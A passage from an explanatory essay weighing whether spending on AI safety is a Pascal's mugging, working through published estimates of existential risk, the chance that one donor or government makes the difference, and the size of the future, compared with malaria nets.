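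0.65 × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.1%

This equals Greaves and MacAskill's cautious minimum, which is still 1,000 times Lewis's limit.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no theory for predicting it as there is for an asteroid's path. On this view, a figure like 10% looks far more precise than the judgment behind it.

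Most forecasters would agree that the evidence is poor. Karger replies that people who debate AI policy already assume either that the risk is large enough to matter or that it isn't, and that stating a number lets others see and challenge that assumption. He also suspects that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still agree on many precautions. If so, governments may not need a reliable number to choose sensible policies, though comparing AI safety with malaria nets requires at least a rough one.

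Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, a person should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. If safety work is better than malaria nets at every point in the range, then it is better overall. If it is better at some points and worse at others, there may be no answer about which is better. Greaves and MacAskill think safety work is better throughout any reasonable range, but admit they are less sure of this than of their claim about a single best estimate.

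Another response is to avoid gambles with unknown odds, as many people do. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. This preference seems to favour malaria nets, whose benefits are well measured. Greaves and MacAskill consider it irrational, and argue that it wouldn't clearly favour nets anyway.

Suppose you already stand to win $100 if someone draws a red ball from the unknown urn. If you can add a $100 bet on black for the same draw, you should, because you will then win $100 whatever the colour. The second bet also has unknown odds, but taking it removes the uncertainty. Humanity's prospects are already very uncertain, so an altruist who dislikes unknown odds should ask whether safety work increases or reduces that uncertainty, and they see no reason to think it increases it.

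### How low the risk could go

Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which their argument fails. Suppose that only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove only 0.001% of that risk. A billion dollars is 10⁷ lots of $100, so each $100 saves

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁷ = 0.001 lives

At $4,000 a life, $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives, 25 times as many.

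They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable, but accept that others disagree. Their cautious figures assume that $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk. On those figures, $100 saves 100 lives even if there are only 10¹⁴ future people. If we lower only the risk, to 0.001%, $100 still saves one life, 40 times as many as it would if spent on bed nets. The argument fails in their example mainly because the example also assumes that the money is 1,000 times less effective at reducing the risk.

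One can also work out how low the risk would have to be for safety work and nets to save equal numbers of lives. The answer depends on how many people count and on what $1 billion achieves. (The first row assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone.)

| Lives at stake | Break-even risk if $1 billion removes 1% of it | Break-even risk if $1 billion removes 0.001% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, the people alive today | 0.3% | None: nets always win |
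| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 1 in 40 quadrillion | 1 in 40 trillion |

If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, safety work is at least as good as bed nets when the risk is above about 0.3%, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The AI experts' estimate of 3% could fall a long way before reaching that threshold, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is just above it. If the risk is below the threshold, as in the sceptics' estimate of 0.1%, safety work is better than nets only if future people count, though most people would still guard against a risk of that size.

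The public's second answer, 1 in 30 million, falls in the disputed range. At that probability, if there will be 10¹⁴ future people, $100 spent on safety work would save about 0.003 lives, so bed nets would be better. If there will be 10¹⁸, it would save about 33, but the case for safety work would then rest on multiplying a very small probability by a very large number of future people.

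## The chance that one person, donation or government makes the difference

Even if forecasters agreed about the risk from AI, they would still have to ask whether anyone can change it. Thornley's April 2026 story about God's coin shows why a high p(doom) doesn't answer the charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging.

### The stranger who can fix God's coin

The stranger stops you in a dark alley and offers to make the coin land on heaven instead of hell if you give him your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in a "bajillion". He points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people, so by your own estimate, giving him your wallet would save about five people from hell in expectation.

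Few people would hand a stranger their wallet for a 1 in 2 bajillion chance of making the difference, even if the baseline risk were 50%.

Thornley thinks AI safety is different because the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who may decide it. He gives no figure, and says only that your chances are far better than 1 in a bajillion. That is a low bar, and influence fades with each acquaintance. Suppose a message has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through at each of four steps, and a leader who hears it has a 1 in 100 chance of averting the catastrophe as a result. The sender's chance of making the difference is

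0.1⁴ × 0.01 = 1 in a million

If the chance at each step is 1 in 100, the result is 1 in 10 billion. The figures are invented, but the first case gives Lewis's conservative limit and the second gives the probability he calls "reasonably pascalian", so being four steps from power doesn't settle whether the chance is Pascalian. One reader added that American legislators and their staff are easy to reach and often already distrust technology companies. Approaching them would shorten the chain, though it would end with someone less powerful than a president.

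Another reader thought Thornley had misunderstood people who answer the charge by citing a high p(doom). The reader said they are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and assume that large-scale action could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted that assumption for governments. But he had mostly heard the reply from people reassuring individuals who feared they were being mugged into a career in AI safety, and individuals can't assume they would make a difference.

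Governments acting together can have a large chance of making the difference. If Belfield is right that good policies could cut Ord's one-in-six risk by 1–10%, adopting them would have between a 1 in 600 and a 1 in 60 chance of averting a catastrophe. Even the lower figure is above the level Buffon thought could be ignored.

### What the published figures imply

Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, sets out what someone in the field might believe. There is a 10% chance that people create superintelligence within a century, and a 30% chance that they can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable researchers who start now and spend their careers on it add 1% of that 30%. Their chance of making the difference is

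0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,300. Each member's share is 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000.

Wiblin defends the 1% by noting that five more people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%, which implies that only about 25 people were then working on AI safety. Many more do now, so a new researcher probably adds less. But 10% also looks much too low for the chance of superintelligence this century. If we raise it to 90%, which is close to what Ord's latest dates imply for transformative AI, and assume that each researcher adds only a hundredth as much, one career has a 1 in 185,000 chance of making the difference, which is still five times Lewis's limit.

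These figures depend on whether the safety problem is real and how hard it is to solve. Wiblin says it may turn out to be a misunderstanding, fairly easy, almost impossible, or a problem where success could go either way. More work matters mainly in the last case, and in 2015 he thought people had done too little research to know which was true.

By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. A $10,000 gift would then have a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference. They give the same chance when they discuss fanaticism, but say there that the reduction costs $10 billion, which would make the chance only 1 in 100 billion. The $10 billion is probably a mistake, since they use $1 billion everywhere else. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) also uses $1 billion and gets 1 in 10 billion.

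Dividing the effect in proportion to the money is a simplification. Greaves and MacAskill defend it on the grounds that organisations in the field accept gifts of any size and that funders tend to pay for the best projects first, so early money should achieve more than its proportional share. By the same reasoning, their estimate may now be too high, because they wrote when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to their argument.

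Their asteroid example shows that a government programme can have a tiny chance of making the difference too. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012, and by then it had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. They assume that advance warning of a large impact would cut the chance of extinction by a twentieth. Multiplying this by the risk of such an impact in an average century, and by the 1% chance that it would cause extinction, gives

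1/1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

for the whole survey, or about 1 in 3 billion. Each $100 bought a reduction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Tarsney uses deliberately cautious figures for biosecurity. He takes the superforecasters' 1% risk of extinction this century, attributes a tenth of it to biotechnology and assumes that $250 billion would remove 1% of that tenth:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 250 billion = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar

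| Action | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Five careers in AI safety (Wiblin) | 1 in 3,300 | Above every threshold |
| One of those careers | 1 in 17,000 | Below Buffon's threshold, but 60 times Lewis's limit |
| $1 billion on AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times Lewis's limit |
| $250 billion on biosecurity (Tarsney) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times Lewis's limit |
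| $250 billion on health systems (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 2.2 million | About half of Lewis's limit |
| The Spaceguard Survey, $71 million | 1 in 3 billion | A 3,000th of Lewis's limit |
| $10,000 on AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | "Reasonably pascalian", for Lewis |
| $10,000 on biosecurity (Tarsney) | 1 in 2.5 trillion | 800 times Monton's threshold |
| $100 on Spaceguard | 1 in 2 quadrillion | At Monton's threshold |
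| $10,000 on finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 33 quadrillion | Below every threshold |

A higher estimate of the risk raises a donor's chance of averting the catastrophe, but not by enough to take it out of the disputed range. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, a $10,000 gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of averting the catastrophe. A donor would need to give $1 million to reach Lewis's limit, or $100 million on the cautious figures. Monton's threshold excludes almost no donors, because even on the cautious figures a gift of five cents reaches it.

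Greaves and MacAskill looked for an everyday decision that depends on a probability as low as 1 in 10 billion. The closest they found was wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion. They doubt that this reduction in risk is why people wear one.

Other estimates of what money can achieve are much more hopeful. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by a full percentage point. That is a reduction of 10⁻¹³ per dollar, 2,500 times the biosecurity figure. Someone who gives Todd's estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no reduction, should still expect 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar, or 25 times the biosecurity figure. The average therefore depends heavily on how much probability we give the optimistic estimates, and nobody has good data for setting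 that probability.

### Is voting a fair comparison?

People vote although one vote almost never decides an election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election, using polls taken about a week before it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most, and the national average was 1 in 60 million, according to CEI's *The Long Odds of Voting*. An earlier analysis, *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, also gives about 1 in 10 million for close elections such as 1992, with roughly tenfold differences between states. For 2024, a calculation from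 Silver's forecast put the chance that an extra vote for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania would decide the election at about 1 in 3 million.

Ord proved a more general result, reported in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). In a contested election with a single national or local count, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. He assumes only that the probability distribution of vote shares has a single peak.

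It is easy to see roughly why. Suppose n people vote and the underdog has a probability q of winning. The underdog wins on about n/2 of the possible counts, so each of those has an average probability of q ÷ (n/2). If the peak is on the favourite's side, the counts become more likely as they approach a tie, so

chance of a tie ≥ 2q/n

With a million voters and a 10% chance for the underdog, that is at least 1 in 5 million. If the better candidate would benefit each of n citizens by an amount v, and a vote has a 1/n chance of being decisive, its expected value is

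1/n × n × v = v

The size of the electorate cancels out, so voting is worthwhile, as Ord says, if electing the better candidate helps the average citizen more than voting burdens you.

This is a good reason to act on a probability below Lewis's limit, but it doesn't justify acting on one as small as the donor's. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, a donor would have to give $10 million to have the same chance of making the difference as a swing-state voter had in 2008. Voting takes perhaps an hour, while $10,000 could buy malaria nets that save two or three lives. In defending longtermism against a different objection, Greaves and MacAskill mention voters, protesters and a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. All of them may have a duty to act, although their actions offer any particular person only a tiny expected benefit. Greaves and MacAskill concede that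 none of these people has to give up a chance to save many identified lives.

People also have reasons to vote that don't depend on breaking a tie. Readers of Thornley's post pointed out that democracy needs most people to take part, and that the size of a majority influences what politicians do afterwards. Wiblin compares AI safety to medical research, which may be a closer comparison than voting for someone choosing a career. One reader objected that cancer researchers make useful breakthroughs every year and can tell when they have, whereas safety researchers may never know whether they prevented anything.

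### Small shares of a large effort

Yudkowsky applies his rule against tiny probabilities to whole projects, not to each dollar they receive. He first asks whether a project has a serious chance of saving the world. If it does, he thinks humanity should put a lot of effort into it, and individuals should do more if hardly anyone else is. Donors can then choose between projects by comparing how much the next dollar adds to the probability of a good outcome. In his view, an argument for a project becomes a Pascal's wager only if someone gives the whole route to success a tiny probability and then uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

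One of Thornley's readers made a similar point by changing the story of the coin. Suppose a huge number of small payments would each remove an equal, tiny part of the risk of hell. Someone who refuses each one as a mugging leaves the whole risk in place, although making all the payments would have removed it at a reasonable total cost.

This is a good answer to a critic who dismisses a donation just because its share is small. If everyone alive had an equal share in preventing an otherwise certain extinction, and together they were sure to succeed, each share would be only 1 in 8 billion, but nobody would call the project Pascalian.

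But Spaceguard seems to fail Yudkowsky's test, because its overall chance of preventing extinction was only about 1 in 3 billion. One could reply that the survey also helps protect people from smaller asteroids, or that it belongs to a much longer effort to defend Earth. The second reply depends on where we draw the boundaries of a project. If the project is "everything people do to save the world", a crank building a machine in his garage is also contributing to an effort with a serious chance of success. So we also need evidence that the contribution adds to that chance. Balfour's pint fails this second test, because there is no reason to think it would help stop the plague.

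### Judging contributions together

Kosonen examines whether someone who ignores tiny probabilities can dismiss longtermism by ignoring her own chance of making a difference. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and, in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, considers it the strongest of three such arguments. It divides the possibilities facing a philanthropist with $10,000 into three:

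| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Her gift decides | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| If she gives to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| If she does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If she ignores the middle column, giving to AI safety is no better than doing nothing, and malaria nets are better than both.

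The rule can make her preferences circular when she has more options. Kosonen supposes a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe and, to keep the numbers simple, a philanthropist who ignores differences in risk below two percentage points. Malaria nets would save two lives, a pure safety project would cut the risk to 3%, and a mixed project would cut it to 4% and save one life. The philanthropist prefers the pure project to the nets, because a two-point difference is large enough to count. She prefers the nets to the mixed project, because she ignores the one-point difference and two lives are better than one. But she also prefers the mixed project to the pure one, because she again ignores one point and one life is better than none.

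Kosonen's other objection concerns groups. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems could each try to hit it at a small cost. Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. If they all try, the chance that every one misses is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.005%

If each operator ignores one-in-a-million chances, nobody tries to stop the asteroid and it hits. Kosonen concludes that people who discount small probabilities must ask whether everyone together has a significant chance of making a difference. They could lower the threshold below which they ignore a chance until such disasters no longer happen, or assess all the relevant choices as if one person were making them.

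In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) concludes that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, whether or not we should judge contributions together. If we should, the philanthropist can't ignore her gift, because she and the other donors together have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe with $1 billion. If we shouldn't, people who discount small probabilities would let the asteroid hit, which is a reason to reject discounting.

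Some efforts remain long shots even when everyone's contributions are judged together. If a googolplex of people all pay the same mugger, their combined chance of a reward is no higher than one person's, because it depends entirely on whether he has magical powers. More AI safety researchers improve the odds if the problem is a close call, as more defence systems do, but if it is insoluble, they make no difference, like extra people paying the mugger. The combined chance that they make the difference therefore can't exceed the probability that extra work could solve the problem.

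A commenter on *Summary*, an outline of Kosonen's paper, rejects the collective step because a donor doesn't control what anyone else does. If the other donors will give the same amount whatever she decides, she can't use their combined chance of success to judge what her own $10,000 will achieve. The commenter thinks a utilitarian in particular should compare the outcomes of the available choices, and sees no reason to follow a rule just because things would go well if everyone followed it.

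Kosonen considers several answers. Groups may have reasons of their own that their members share. A person may also have a reason to help bring about a result even when her contribution almost certainly won't decide it. Another answer uses evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If similar donors tend to make similar choices, your decision to give is evidence that many others will give too. The commenter finds that theory plausible but doubts that the correlations among people on Earth are strong enough to matter. Kosonen also admits that it is hard to say whose choices count. If we include enough people, or even distant aliens, we may never ignore a small probability.

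This is a good objection to asking a lone donor to act as if she controlled the whole movement. It doesn't affect someone who maximises expected value, since she already counts only her own small share. It matters less to a government or large foundation, which can decide how much to spend on a whole programme.

### When an action could backfire

In Thornley's alley, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but one reader pointed out that in AI safety, a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. The reader added that most people in the field think some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should take this into account. For example, research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably could also make them easier to sell, and so speed up a race between companies.

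The figure that matters for expected value is therefore a difference:

net effect = chance of averting a catastrophe − chance of causing one

If a gift has a 10 in 100 billion chance of averting a catastrophe and an 8 in 100 billion chance of causing one, it reduces the net risk by 2 in 100 billion. If the chance of causing one is instead 12 in 100 billion, the gift increases the risk, and the donor would do better to keep the money. A small error in estimating either chance can therefore make a harmful gift look beneficial, or a beneficial one look harmful.

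Greaves and MacAskill accept that trivial choices, such as where to go shopping, have unforeseeable effects on the distant future, but they think these cancel out when we compare the options. Funding AI safety is different, in their view, because it has an intended effect. They consider it too pessimistic to insist that such funding is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. Their argument is plausible for the field as a whole but weaker for any particular project, especially one that experts disagree about.

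They also imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the far future, who might have spread Christianity by force without realising how much science would matter. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as one more possibility and still act on our best estimates. This lets us keep calculating, but it doesn't tell us whether the missing considerations would count for or against a project.

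Larger actors can overcome the problem of tiny probabilities more easily than the possibility that their actions will increase existential risk. A government that can lower the risk by one percentage point can probably raise it by as much. Combining contributions doesn't help either, because a thousand donors to a harmful line of research will do more damage than one.

Donors can also fund research into which projects help, or save their money until they know more. Greaves and MacAskill think these options strengthen their case, since someone who says nothing can be done must also show that further research wouldn't find anything. Wiblin says there are strong arguments for working on the problem later. But a donor who waits too long may not learn what would have worked until after powerful AI has arrived.

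## Whether the case for safety needs an astronomically large future

If a donation averts a catastrophe, the good it does depends on how many people go on to live because of it, and nobody knows whether that is a few billion or more than 10⁴⁰. A donor may be relying on a small chance that the donation makes the difference, and also on the third tiny probability, which is the chance that the survivors' descendants fill the galaxy.

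### Three estimates of future people

Greaves and MacAskill begin with six scenarios, which differ in where people live and whether some of them are conscious computer programs:

| Where people live | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest figure assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

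These figures are so far apart that the largest scenario you haven't ruled out usually decides the expected number of future people. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds

10⁻⁴ × 10³⁶ = 10³² lives

which is a quintillion times the figure for Earth. Pessimism has much less effect. If you think there is a 50% chance that nobody will live after us, the expected number only halves.

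Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and think any reasonable estimate would be at least that high. A 0.1% chance of the Solar System scenario is enough to produce it. But they sympathise with readers who worry that the argument is then "driven purely by tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios", so they add two lower estimates. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, follows from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, excludes space settlement and digital minds entirely.

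They then work out how many lives $100 would save on each estimate:

| Use of $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All three kinds of prevention beat nets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety does, although pandemic prevention comes close. The original Spaceguard Survey would also have beaten nets, at 0.05 lives per $100. So on these figures, the case for AI safety doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds, but the case for looking for more asteroids needs at least a small chance of one or the other. But AI safety also has the least data behind it. Its row rests on the judgment that $1 billion would remove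 1% of a 0.1% risk.

If that judgment is right, each $100 spent on AI safety cuts the risk by 10⁻¹². It then saves as many lives as $100 spent on nets if 25 billion lives are at stake, about three times the number of people alive today. The case for AI safety therefore doesn't need a future with 10¹⁴ people.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reach 10¹⁴ by a different route. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century:

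0.001 × 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ lives

They think it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure that we won't last that long. This argument doesn't rely on space settlement, but all the expected lives still come from a scenario with a probability of one in 1,000.

Their example is a $20 billion asteroid deflection system which, according to a 2007 estimate, would halve a one-in-a-million risk. That would save 50 million expected lives at $400 each. But in a later paper, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of a large asteroid strike this century at 1 in 150 million. Halving that risk would cost $60,000 per life, even if every such strike caused extinction.

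These totals also count a life in the distant future as much as a life today. If we discounted wellbeing by 1% a year, someone living 1,000 years from now would count about 1/20,000 as much as someone living now. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount on wellbeing would defeat their argument, but hardly any moral philosophers accept one.

### How long would the difference last?

Anyone who multiplies a reduction in risk by 10¹⁴ lives assumes that humanity, once saved, will have that many descendants. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks what happens if the benefit of saving humanity tends to fade over time.

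A philanthropist has $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it buys 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on research into dangerous pathogens, it slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate how slightly, Tarsney imagines everyone on Earth working on nothing but survival for all of those thousand years, and supposes that this would raise the chance by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by

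0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

This is deliberately low, since early work on a neglected problem probably achieves more than the average hour.

After those thousand years, something may happen that makes the earlier rescue irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if we had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved and taken our place. Let r be the yearly rate of such events. The chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. If civilisation produces V(t) years of healthy life in year t, and the universe can support life until year T, the value of the research is

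EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ V(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where p is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ above. The last factor works like a discount rate. With r at 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the difference lasts 10,000 years, but only a 0.005% chance that it lasts 100,000.

In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, for up to 500 million years. If r isn't too small, the integral is close to 6 billion divided by r, so

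EV ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

To match the 10,000 years from public health, r must be as low as 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 83 million per year. Tarsney finds this extremely demanding, because the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone be higher than that.

In the other version, settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of the time they have been travelling, so over part of the range a tenfold cut in r makes survival 10,000 times as valuable. The research now has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. Tarsney considers this plausible but not obvious.

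Much of the difficulty comes from the tiny value of p. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI imply that $1 million cuts the risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times p. With that figure, in the version where humanity never leaves Earth, safety work beats public health as long as r is below 0.006 per year, or about 45% per century. The amount by which a given sum reduces the risk therefore matters at least as much as whether humanity settles space.

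Tarsney also thinks it is a mistake to use a single value for anything this uncertain. We should surely give at least a one-in-1,000 chance to space settlement, and a one-in-1,000 chance to r being as low as one in a million. Those two guesses make the research at least 47 times as valuable as public health. If we also give a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance that they surround each star with machinery to run 10²⁵ simulated people, the research becomes over 100 billion times as valuable as public health.

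But the research now comes out ahead of public health because of very improbable futures. On these guesses, space settlement with a low r has a probability of one in a million and the money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference, so the chance of both is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney says that most of the value of a typical project could depend on a combination with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which would be below even Monton's threshold. Someone more hopeful, who thinks $1 million might cut the risk by 10⁻⁷ and that the vast futures are more likely than not, might have to ignore probabilities as high as 10⁻⁸, or higher, before preferring public health.

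It is hard to say who is right. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of those simulated populations might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney found this overconfident but conceded that the evidence doesn't prove it wrong. The paper concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if we are happy to maximise expected value, but that otherwise a worry about fanaticism remains.

### Does high risk make survival less valuable?

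In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists forget how many later dangers humanity would have to survive. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity lasts another billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to get existential risk below about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk about 100,000 times higher.

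If the risk stays at 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last only

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries

With 10 billion people per century, that is 40 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ was 2,500 times as high.

This leads to a surprising result in *High risk, low reward*, another of his papers. Let r now be the risk per century and v the value of one century of human life. Someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, which raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, counting this century and the ones we can expect to follow. The benefit is therefore

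(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of removing a given share of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A more dangerous world gives us more risk to remove, but what we save is likely to be lost sooner. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of human life. If we instead compare equal absolute cuts, such as one percentage point, each cut is worth less when the risk is high.

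This defeats the claim that every tiny reduction in risk has astronomical value, but it doesn't show that bed nets are a better use of money. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this century is worth 10 billion ÷ 0.2 = 50 billion lives. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, it saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is half the cost of saving a life with bed nets, but far more than the cost on their main estimate, where $100 saves a trillion lives.

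Pandemic prevention does much worse. Thorstad revises a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, assuming that total existential risk is 20% per century and that the programme helps only in this century. Under one of the estimate's three models of pandemic risk, the cost of saving a year of life rises from $18–50 to $35,000–100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

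Thorstad also thinks longtermists confuse the number of people a planet could support with the number who will live there. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3, and in many countries she has well below two. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is close to the 25 billion lives at which AI safety and bed nets are equally good on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures.

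Space settlement could also be slower than Tarsney supposes. If settlers spend 1,000 years filling each new planet before moving on, Tarsney's pathogen research beats public health only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century, rather than about 1.3%.

The main reply is that we are living through a "time of perils", an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. We have recently acquired the power to destroy ourselves, and if we learn to manage it, the risk will fall and stay low. *High risk, low reward* shows how much this would matter. Suppose someone removes a tenth of this century's risk of 20%, and the risk later falls to 0.1% per century:

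| How long the risk stays at 20% | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 centuries of human life |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

So the time of perils has to end soon, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad doubts both. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but says little about how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that real societies spend too little on safety. Tarsney adds that settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes but might do little against AI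 or engineered pathogens.

Thorstad leaves out one version of the reply, which is that advanced AI could end the time of perils by helping to control every other danger. This version probably matters most to people who work on AI safety.

Another reply is that we only need to give the time of perils some chance of being true. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that survivors last a billion years, the expected number of future people is back at 10¹⁴. This is correct, but it makes the argument look more Pascalian. Shivani's $10,000 had a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference, and the chance that it also leads to that long future is only 1 in 10 trillion. A defender who answers Thorstad this way has to explain why such small probabilities should count.

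### Counting only people alive today

We can avoid this problem by ignoring the far future altogether. Greaves and MacAskill don't make the following calculation, but it uses their cautious figure that $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the money saves

8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 lives

at $12,500 each. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so on these figures they are three times as good.

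The comparison depends heavily on the baseline risk, and the two are equal at about 0.3% if $1 billion removes 1% of it. The next table applies the same arithmetic to some of the published risk estimates, and also shows what happens if the money is only a tenth as effective:

| Baseline risk from AI | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of it | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
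| Ord: 10% | $125 | $1,250 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% | $420 | $4,200 |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's minimum: 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 |

Someone who cares only about people already born can therefore prefer AI safety to bed nets if they accept Ord's estimate. If they accept the superforecasters' estimate instead, that preference also requires spending on AI safety to be about as effective as Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

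The calculation is crude. Ord's 10% includes catastrophes that people survive, so multiplying it by 8 billion deaths exaggerates the benefit. Many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, although others will have been born by then. And malaria mostly kills young children, who lose more years of life than the average victim of extinction would.

Pandemic prevention looks like very poor value if we count only people alive today and only the risk of extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk enough to save about 3,600 lives in expectation, at $69 million each. The better argument for the spending is that it also prevents pandemics that kill millions without causing extinction.

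### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case for living people with the standard methods of cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord they take a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war over a century. Together these come to

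1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

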